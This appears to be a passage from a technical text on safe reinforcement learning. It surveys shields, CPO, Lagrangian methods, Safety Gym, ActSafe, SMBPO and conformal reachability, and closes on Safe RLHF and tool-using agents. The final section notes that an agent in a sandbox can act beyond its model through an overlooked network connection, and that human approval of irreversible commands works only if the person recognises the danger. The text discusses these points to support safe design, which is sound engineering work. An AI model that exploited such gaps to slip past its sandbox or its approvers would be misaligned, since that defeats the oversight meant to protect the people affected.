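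The shield keeps a list of every state the machine could be in, given the agent's observations and actions so far. It approves an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, some policy can still avoid danger from every state on the updated list. The shield doesn't need probabilities, because even unlikely states must stay on the list. It can keep the agent out of unsafe states as long as its model includes every transition that can really happen. If the agent must also be able to reach a goal, the model must also exclude impossible transitions.

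This makes the agent cautious. If a parked van 6 m ahead might hide a child, the list contains both possibilities until the car can see behind the van. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² must then slow to $\sqrt{2 \times 8 \times 6} \approx 9.8$ m/s to be able to stop within that distance, even when nobody is there. The agent can shorten the list by gathering information. In one of the test environments, for example, it can scan the whole grid instead of moving.

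Carr and colleagues tested the shield in six grid environments. The table shows the average number of violations over 5,000 episodes for one of the learning algorithms, REINFORCE, with at most one violation per episode.

| Setting | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
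| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Giving the agent the list of possible states without the shield did not make it safe, because the list doesn't show what an action will lead to. The shields took only minutes to compute, but the grids were small, and the computing time can grow exponentially with the number of states. Krasowski and colleagues suggest particle filters for partially observable problems, but these track a random sample of possible states, so they can miss a rare but dangerous one.

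Missing information can make confidence bounds narrow and wrong. Suppose 1% of the roads that look wet to a car's camera are covered in black ice. After braking on 10,000 such roads, the car has skidded about 100 times and estimates the risk of skidding at 1%, with a standard error of 0.1%. In a cold week, half of those roads are icy and the risk is 50%, but the bound is still about 1%. The proof requires all measurements in the same apparent state to come from the same distribution, and the hidden ice makes that false.

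Designers can also narrow the specification to what the sensors cover. Passive orientation safety does this by making others responsible for collisions from behind.

### When the environment changes

Most of the proofs assume that the transition probabilities and the safety function stay the same over time. Bennett and colleagues say this loses no generality, because the designer can include the time in the state. That works for changes that repeat in every episode, such as daylight fading during a delivery round. But when brakes wear out over years, including the time makes every moment a new state, which the agent can measure at most once.

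Suppose a car's braking deceleration falls steadily from 8 to 6 m/s² over two years. An agent that averages all its data from that period will estimate 7 m/s² and expect to need 28.6 m to stop from 20 m/s. If it starts braking 28.6 m from an obstacle, it will hit the obstacle at 7.6 m/s. The estimate appeared more certain as data accumulated, even though it was becoming less accurate.

Using only the last month of data reduces the error but widens the confidence band. The designer also needs a limit on how fast the brakes can deteriorate, and a sudden leak of brake fluid would exceed that limit. A shield designed for the worst brakes the car will ever have needs no such estimate, but the car must keep the longer distance from its first day.

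The definition of unsafe can change too. Once the cleaning robot's owner has a crawling baby, some actions that used to be safe become dangerous. SABRE doesn't query them again, because all its remaining candidates still classify them as safe.

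## What deep reinforcement learning does in place of the assumptions

Many of the machines engineers most want to train, such as walking robots and cars that steer by camera, meet few of these assumptions. Engineers train them with deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent the policy, the estimated values and often a model of the environment. These networks can handle images and dozens of variables, but using them removes properties that the safety proofs rely on.

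The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues repeatedly calls a planner that returns the best policy for the current reward. Deep reinforcement learning instead trains a neural network by gradient descent, which makes small parameter changes that seem to help and can stall at a policy far from the best. SLUCB-QVI relies on features that the designer fixed in advance, whereas a network changes its features with every update. An ensemble of networks also doesn't provide valid confidence sets, because the true outcome may fall outside the range of their predictions.

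The agent then can't reliably check whether a policy meets the constraint. It usually relies on a cost critic, a network that estimates the expected future cost. If the critic's estimate is 3 units too low, a policy with an average cost of 27 is estimated at 24 and appears to meet a limit of 25.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Joshua Achiam and colleagues published Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) in 2017. It is a deep learning method with a bound on how far each update can violate the constraint. Let $J_C(\pi)$ be the expected discounted cost of a policy and $b$ its limit. The cost advantage $A_C^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the extra cost the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards, compared with following $\pi$ throughout. For any new policy $\pi'$,

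$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \nu^{\pi'},\, a \sim \pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

where $\nu^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of the states that $\pi'$ visits.

The agent can't evaluate the right-hand side before it runs $\pi'$, because its data come from the states that $\pi$ visits. CPO uses those states instead, and keeps the new policy close to the old one so that the error stays small. If the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies is at most $\kappa$, and the new policy meets the constraint on the old policy's states, then

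$$J_C(\pi') \;\le\; b + \frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state.

So even the exact algorithm may violate the constraint, and the bound is loose. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and each step costs at most 1, no policy can cost more than 100. With $\kappa = 0.01$, the bound allows the cost to exceed its limit by about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. For a limit of 5, the bound exceeds 100 once $\epsilon$ is above 0.07, so every policy satisfies it. Capping the excess at one unit when $\epsilon = 0.07$ would require a $\kappa$ of about one in a million, and the agent would learn extremely slowly.

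The implementation adds approximations that the bound does not cover:

1. It replaces the reward and the cost with straight-line approximations around the current policy, and the divergence with a quadratic one.
2. The resulting problem involves the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column per network parameter. For 750,000 parameters that is more than 500 billion entries, so CPO approximates the calculation with an iterative method called conjugate gradients.
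3. It estimates the advantages from a limited batch of episodes, using a critic.
4. It shortens the step until the estimated cost and divergence are acceptable.
5. If no permitted step satisfies the constraint, it ignores the reward and takes a step that lowers the cost.

An agent that started with a safe policy and stayed safe would never need the last step, because it could always keep its current policy.

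### Lagrangian methods

Lagrangian methods are simpler and have no such bound. They are the primal-dual idea with a network as the policy:

$$\max_{\theta}\, \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi_\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi_\theta) - b\big)$$

The algorithm updates the network parameters $\theta$ by gradient ascent. After each update, it changes the multiplier by a step size $\eta$ times the current violation, keeping the multiplier at or above zero.

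This rule makes violations during training almost unavoidable. Suppose the multiplier starts at zero and never falls back to zero. After $K$ updates, it equals the step size $\eta$ times the sum of all the violations, with safe policies counting as negative. If the right multiplier is 3.5 and $\eta$ is 0.05, the agent must accumulate a net 70 units of excess cost to reach it, however well the network learns. A larger step size reduces this total but makes the multiplier swing more widely. Starting at 3.5 would avoid the problem, but nobody knows the right value in advance.

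Setting the limit to zero does not give zero violations either. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods that constrain every step, reports this failure for both CPO and Lagrangian methods. One theoretical reason is that if costs cannot be negative, no policy can get below a limit of zero, so the Slater constant is zero and updates never lower the multiplier. One response in the survey, SSAC, trains a second network that gives each state its own multiplier. Another, AutoCost, searches for a different cost function that leads to fewer violations. Both aim for a safe policy at the end of training, but neither is proven to find one.

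### Safety Gym and later benchmarks

Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei of OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 to compare such methods. A simulated robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while it avoids hazards. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the usual limit is 25 units of cost per episode. Despite its theorem, CPO failed to keep to the limit in nearly all the environments, which the authors attributed to approximation errors. Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms, which have no such theorem, came close to the limit by the end of training, though they earned less reward than unconstrained agents.

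A limit of 25 is lenient for a real machine. An agent that incurs exactly 25 units of cost in every episode accumulates 125,000 units over five million training steps, or 5,000 episodes, and still counts as safe.

Researchers still use these tasks, often through a 2023 successor called Safety-Gymnasium. Recent methods do much better during training, but they usually start with data. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a network-based algorithm on five simulated tasks, including a Safety Gym navigation task, a humanoid and a four-legged robot. The algorithm first trained on recorded data, which could come from an unsafe policy, and then learned by acting. In 25 runs per task, it stayed within the limit throughout the second phase. MBPO, a standard model-based algorithm without a safety mechanism, exceeded the limit in some tasks.

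The 25 runs shared five starting points, so they provide less information than 25 independent runs would. Even if the runs were independent, a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 11% per run, at 95% confidence.

### ActSafe and its theorem

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) shows what happens to a guarantee when engineers scale up a method, because it contains both a theorem and a version for camera images. The theorem concerns a machine whose next state is $f(s,a)$ plus noise, where $f$ is unknown. It makes these assumptions:

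- The dynamics and the cost are Lipschitz continuous, and all policies are continuous.
- The noise is Gaussian, with the same known variance at every step.
- The agent starts with at least one policy that meets the constraint.
- Each component of $f$ has an RKHS norm of at most $B$, so a Gaussian process with the right multiplier gives a valid confidence band.

The agent keeps the set $\mathcal{M}_n$ of all dynamics that fit inside every confidence band so far. Its pessimistic estimate of a policy's cost is the worst case over this set, $P_n(\pi) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n} J_C(\pi, f)$. A new policy $\pi$ joins the safe set if some policy $\pi'$ already in the set satisfies

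$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le b$$

where $D$ is an upper bound on how much the cost can change between the two policies. This is SafeOpt's rule with whole policies in place of machine settings. If the true dynamics are in $\mathcal{M}_n$, then $J_C(\pi) \le J_C(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le b$, so the new policy is safe too.

In the first phase, the agent runs whichever safe policy it expects to produce the most uncertain trajectory, to enlarge the safe set. It then maximises reward within that set. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy it runs has an expected cost within the limit. After enough episodes, its policy is also within $\epsilon$ of the best one it can reach through safe steps.

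The steps can be tiny. If two policies differ by at most $x$ in every state, the distance over $T$ steps can be as large as

$$D = T L_c\, x + \frac{T^2 C_{\max} L_f\, x}{\sigma}$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost per step, $L_c$ and $L_f$ are the Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Take the car with 100 steps per episode and 4 units of slack, and set $\sigma$ to 0.1 and the other constants to 1. The new policy may then differ from the old one by at most 0.00004 in each action. The number of episodes in the theorem grows with $T^6$, which for this car is a trillion before any other factor comes in.

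### ActSafe without its theorem

Searching over this safe set is impractical, so the practical rule accepts any policy whose cost is within the limit under every model in the current confidence set. The guarantee still holds as long as that set contains the true dynamics, and the rule no longer needs $D$. But the safety argument now depends entirely on the confidence set, which the version for images replaces with a few neural networks.

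That version learns a compressed description of each image and predicts how the description will change. The table compares it with the theorem.

| The theorem uses | The version for images uses |
|---|---|
| The full state | Camera images, from which a network infers the state |
| A policy known to be safe | A warm-up of 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behaviour |
| A confidence set that contains the true dynamics | A few trained networks |
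| A multiplier derived from the norm bound $B$ | A weight $\lambda$ that engineers tune |
| The worst cost over all plausible models | The predicted cost plus $\lambda$ times the networks' disagreement |
| The exact best policy in the safe set | Gradient steps that stay away from the constraint |

For a suitable $\lambda$, the penalised cost in the fifth row would be an upper bound on the true cost. The theory gives no way to find that value for a network, so tuning $\lambda$ is similar to choosing the confidence widths in SafeOpt heuristically. If the networks agree on a wrong prediction, no value works, because their disagreement is close to zero and so is the penalty.

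The gradient steps in the last row use a logarithmic barrier. The agent maximises its reward plus a multiple of $\log(b - J_C)$, a term that falls without limit as the cost approaches $b$. In theory this keeps every intermediate policy within the pessimistic constraint if the estimates of reward, cost and their gradients are unbiased, but As and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally meet this condition. The barrier still helped in their experiments. When they replaced it with a Lagrangian method and kept the same warm-up data, the agent broke the constraint during learning.

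With Gaussian processes, ActSafe incurred no cost during ten episodes on each of two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. A version that planned with the average prediction, without pessimism, was unsafe on both. Even with Gaussian processes, though, no policy for the pendulum task meets the theorem's starting assumption, because the task allowed zero cost for exceeding a speed limit and every policy has some chance of exceeding it under Gaussian noise.

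On three Safety Gym tasks with camera images, ActSafe violated the constraint far less than CPO and two model-based competitors, but earned slightly less reward than the best of them. In three harder tasks with sparse rewards, it exceeded the limit once. These results all exclude the warm-up, which took 200,000 of the five million training steps. A real robot would have to spend the warm-up under supervision or in a place where its mistakes do no harm. In another experiment, the agent trained in a simulator for 300,000 steps before the researchers changed its motors and the floor. It stayed safe with both pessimism and the barrier, but not always without them.

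### Checking a sample of models

Vignola and colleagues test policies against sampled models instead of searching for the worst plausible model. Before learning starts, their algorithm draws $M$ random functions from a Gaussian process, each a candidate for the true dynamics. As data arrive, it trims every candidate to fit inside the confidence band. It runs only policies that meet a slightly tightened constraint under all $M$ candidates.

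The proof needs at least one candidate to lie within a small distance $\zeta$ of the truth everywhere. With $d_x$ state variables, this happens with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$M \;\ge\; \frac{\log \delta}{\log\!\big(1 - e^{-d_x (B^2/2 + \phi(\zeta))}\big)}$$

where $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. The theorem then guarantees that every policy the agent runs meets the constraint on expected cost, with probability at least $1-2\delta$. It assumes the norm bound $B$, Gaussian noise, and a policy that is safe with a margin under all the dynamics that $B$ permits at the start. That last condition demands more than a policy that is safe on the real machine.

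For one state variable, $B = 10$ and 95% confidence, the formula requires more than $10^{22}$ candidates, even with $\phi$ set to zero. The experiments used 30, which is enough at the same confidence and $\phi$ only if $B$ is below about 2.2 for one variable, or 1.1 for the four variables of a pole on a cart. The theorem also does not cover the main experiments because they drew a new random error at every step instead of following one function throughout.

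The observed violations were small nonetheless. The researchers compared three ways of drawing the candidates on the pendulum and the cart, with five runs each. Only the method that redrew its candidates every episode broke a constraint, and only on the cart. Its worst excess there averaged 0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.057. A single unsafe run with an excess of about 0.13, against a limit of 1.5, would produce these figures.

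For larger problems, five neural networks replace the random functions, and Vignola and colleagues state that the theorems do not apply to this version. They ran it on a remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions per second and has to drive around a pile of tyres. They set a limit on the energy lost in collisions, which allowed light contact with the tyres. A safe but slow policy first collected 25,000 transitions, about seven minutes of driving. The algorithm then learned on the track for 75 episodes in each of three runs. It improved on the first policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that averaged the critics' predictions lost more energy in collisions.

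### A penalty large enough to deter a crash

Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO) puts safety into the reward. Thomas, Luo and Ma, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, a 2021 paper, ask how large the penalty for a crash must be to make crashing never worthwhile. They assume deterministic dynamics and a known set of unsafe states. They also assume that once a crash is inevitable, it happens within $H^*$ steps. If the agent receives $-C$ at every step after a crash, the optimal policy avoids all crashes when

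$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

The power of $\gamma$ is there because an agent that discounts the future cares less about a later crash.

A car at 20 m/s on a dry road stops within 2.5 seconds, so at ten decisions per second, $H^*$ is 25. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, any $C$ above 0.29 is enough. On a wet road, stopping takes 3.4 seconds, and $C$ must exceed 0.41. If the designer chose $C = 0.3$, which is enough only on the dry road, an agent on the wet road that could collect the full reward for 34 steps before hitting the obstacle would value that course at about +7.6 and prefer it to standing still for a reward of zero. An error in the braking model can therefore change the agent's preferences as well as its predictions.

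The theorem for a learned model requires the model to be conformant, and the agent plans for the worst next state the model allows. The agent's chosen action is safe in any state where some action still looks at least as good as earning the minimum reward forever.

The implementation uses an ensemble of networks, which need not be conformant, and looks 10 steps ahead because that worked slightly better than 5. It averages over the networks instead of taking the worst case. Thomas and colleagues found that the average worked better, probably because the worst case discouraged exploration. Training begins with random actions. On four simulated robots, SMBPO earned similar or higher rewards than several model-free safe methods, with a fraction of their safety violations. Some falls still occurred, although the theorem would have required none.

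### Certifying the finished policy

An engineer can also train a policy without any guarantee and measure its safety afterwards. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, do this with 1,000 recorded trajectories of a trained policy. They fit a boundary between safe and unsafe regions, and bound the probability of a violation. If $k$ of $N$ trajectories break the constraint and the boundary has $p$ parameters, their bound with confidence $1-\delta$ is

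$$\frac{1}{N}\left(k + p - 1 + \sqrt{2(k + p - 1)\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\right)$$

With 100 violations, 33 parameters and $\delta = 0.001$, this comes to 17.5%, compared with an observed rate of 10%.

The method then trains the policy further, starting from situations that lead towards the disputed region between a strict boundary and a lenient one. The table shows lower and upper bounds on the violation probability for two simulated tasks.

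| Stage | Four-legged robot | Pole on a cart |
|---|---|---|
| After ordinary training | 11–41% | 21–48% |
| After the same amount of ordinary training again | 20–45% | 21–43% |
| After targeted training instead | 9–18% | 10–15% |

Targeted training made the bounds much more informative, but the best certificate still allows a violation in about one trajectory in seven, which would be unacceptable for most physical machines. Counting failures in 1,000 independent episodes would estimate a rate of 12% to within about 3.4 percentage points at the same confidence, although it would not show where the danger is.

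The guarantee needs no model of the dynamics and no bound on their smoothness, but it assumes that all starting states are safe and that trajectories in deployment follow the same distribution as those in the sample. It does not cover the 200,000 episodes of training, and any later update to the policy invalidates it.

### Stronger guarantees need more knowledge

Zhao and colleagues conclude in their survey that designers must trade the strength of a guarantee against the range of machines it covers. The table gives examples from the methods they review.

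| What the designer has | Example | Guarantee during training | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The equations of motion | Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Every step | Exact equations are rarely available |
| An exact simulator | Implicit safe set algorithm | Every step | The simulator must match the machine |
| Recorded transitions and smooth dynamics | The same algorithm with a Gaussian process | Every step, with high probability | The data must cover a grid of states |
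| No model | Lagrangian methods | None | Few limits on the type of machine |

They doubt that such theory is easy to derive for machines as complicated as snake robots and humanoids. ActSafe and the sampling-based method are consistent with this, because each has a theorem for small problems that no longer applies when neural networks replace Gaussian processes.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test for this claim, because its method uses neural networks and gives a probabilistic guarantee for unknown, random dynamics without assuming anything about smoothness. The method first trains a network to predict the next state, then measures the network's errors on held-out trajectories. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, turns these errors into a margin that covers a new trajectory with probability at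 least $1-\alpha$. Reachability analysis then computes everywhere the machine could go within that margin and checks that all of it is safe for a chosen number of steps.

This reduces the trade-off but does not remove it. The method needs representative data instead of knowledge about the dynamics, because conformal prediction requires the new trajectory to be statistically interchangeable with the recorded ones. Recordings of a car driving in summer, for example, would not support a guarantee for driving in winter. The number of recorded trajectories also limits how low a failure probability the method can guarantee. A finite margin requires at least 99 trajectories for $\alpha = 0.01$ and about a million for $\alpha = 10^{-6}$. The guarantee covers only the trained policy, for a limited number of steps, whereas a Hamilton–Jacobi shield also protects the machine during training.

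### Does worst-case theory describe deep learning?

A more basic objection is that worst-case theory explains deep reinforcement learning poorly even without a safety constraint. For *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023), Cassidy Laidlaw, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan assembled 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks, with complete tables of their transitions. They compared existing theoretical bounds with the performance of deep learning algorithms and found that the bounds did not reliably predict which environments the algorithms could solve.

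A different property predicted success much better. Deep learning tended to work when the action that looks best if the agent acts randomly afterwards is also the best action if it acts optimally afterwards. The effective horizon generalises this property. It measures roughly how many steps an agent has to look ahead if it uses random play to estimate the value of what follows those steps.

With 4 actions and 100 steps, there are about $10^{60}$ possible action sequences. But if looking one step ahead is enough, and 100 random continuations per action reveal the best action, the agent needs only 400 episodes per decision, or 40,000 for all 100 steps. A bound that covers the worst environment with the same number of states and actions can't reflect this difference.

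The effective horizon may explain why unconstrained agents learn so quickly, but it helps little with safety during learning, because a safe agent has to give up the kind of exploration it describes. An agent can learn from random play in a simulator because crashes there do no harm. A car that judged a lane change by steering randomly afterwards would soon leave the road. Random play is also a poor way to find rare dangers.

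The opposing view is that a theorem for a simpler setting can still guide design. ActSafe takes three ideas from its theorem, which are to seek out uncertainty, judge safety pessimistically, and run only policies judged safe. The experiments support the second idea in particular. Removing pessimism led to violations with Gaussian processes in simulation, and to higher costs with neural networks on a real race car. The algorithms compared were otherwise similar, so the results are good evidence that pessimism itself makes the difference.

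But the theory does not determine how pessimistic a network-based agent should be. SMBPO dropped the worst case because it hurt performance, and engineers tune ActSafe's $\lambda$ by experiment, which is as risky on a physical machine as tuning SafeOpt's multiplier. Engineers can use a theorem to choose which safeguard to build, but its bound on the probability of failure does not carry over to the version they run.

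### Language models and agents with tools

Developers of language models also use the constrained form. Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harm. It uses a Lagrangian method to maximise expected reward subject to a limit on expected cost. This does not guarantee safety, because the limit applies to an average over many prompts, and harmless answers can offset a dangerous one. The cost model's scores can also be wrong for answers unlike those that people labelled.

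Text generation satisfies two of the earlier assumptions unusually well. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), so each action leads to exactly one known next state. If an answer goes wrong, the developer can delete it and start again from the same prompt. A shield could therefore block any list of forbidden phrases without fail. Defining "unsafe" is harder, because the same chemical instructions may help a student or a poisoner.

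Neither property holds for the outside systems that an agent can reach with tools. When the agent sends an email, transfers money or deletes a customer's records, the command adds to the text predictably, but its effect depends on computers and people that the text does not describe. Deleting the transcript does not restore the records. A command that the agent has never tried may be harmless or irreversible, like "go" in Heaven or Hell.

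Developers can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer that they can restore to an earlier state. This makes resets possible again and limits what a command can affect. The safety argument then depends on a conformant model of the sandbox, one that includes every route to the outside. If developers overlook an open network connection, the agent's next action can have effects that the model excludes. Developers can also require a person to approve irreversible commands, but this works only if the person recognises which commands are dangerous.
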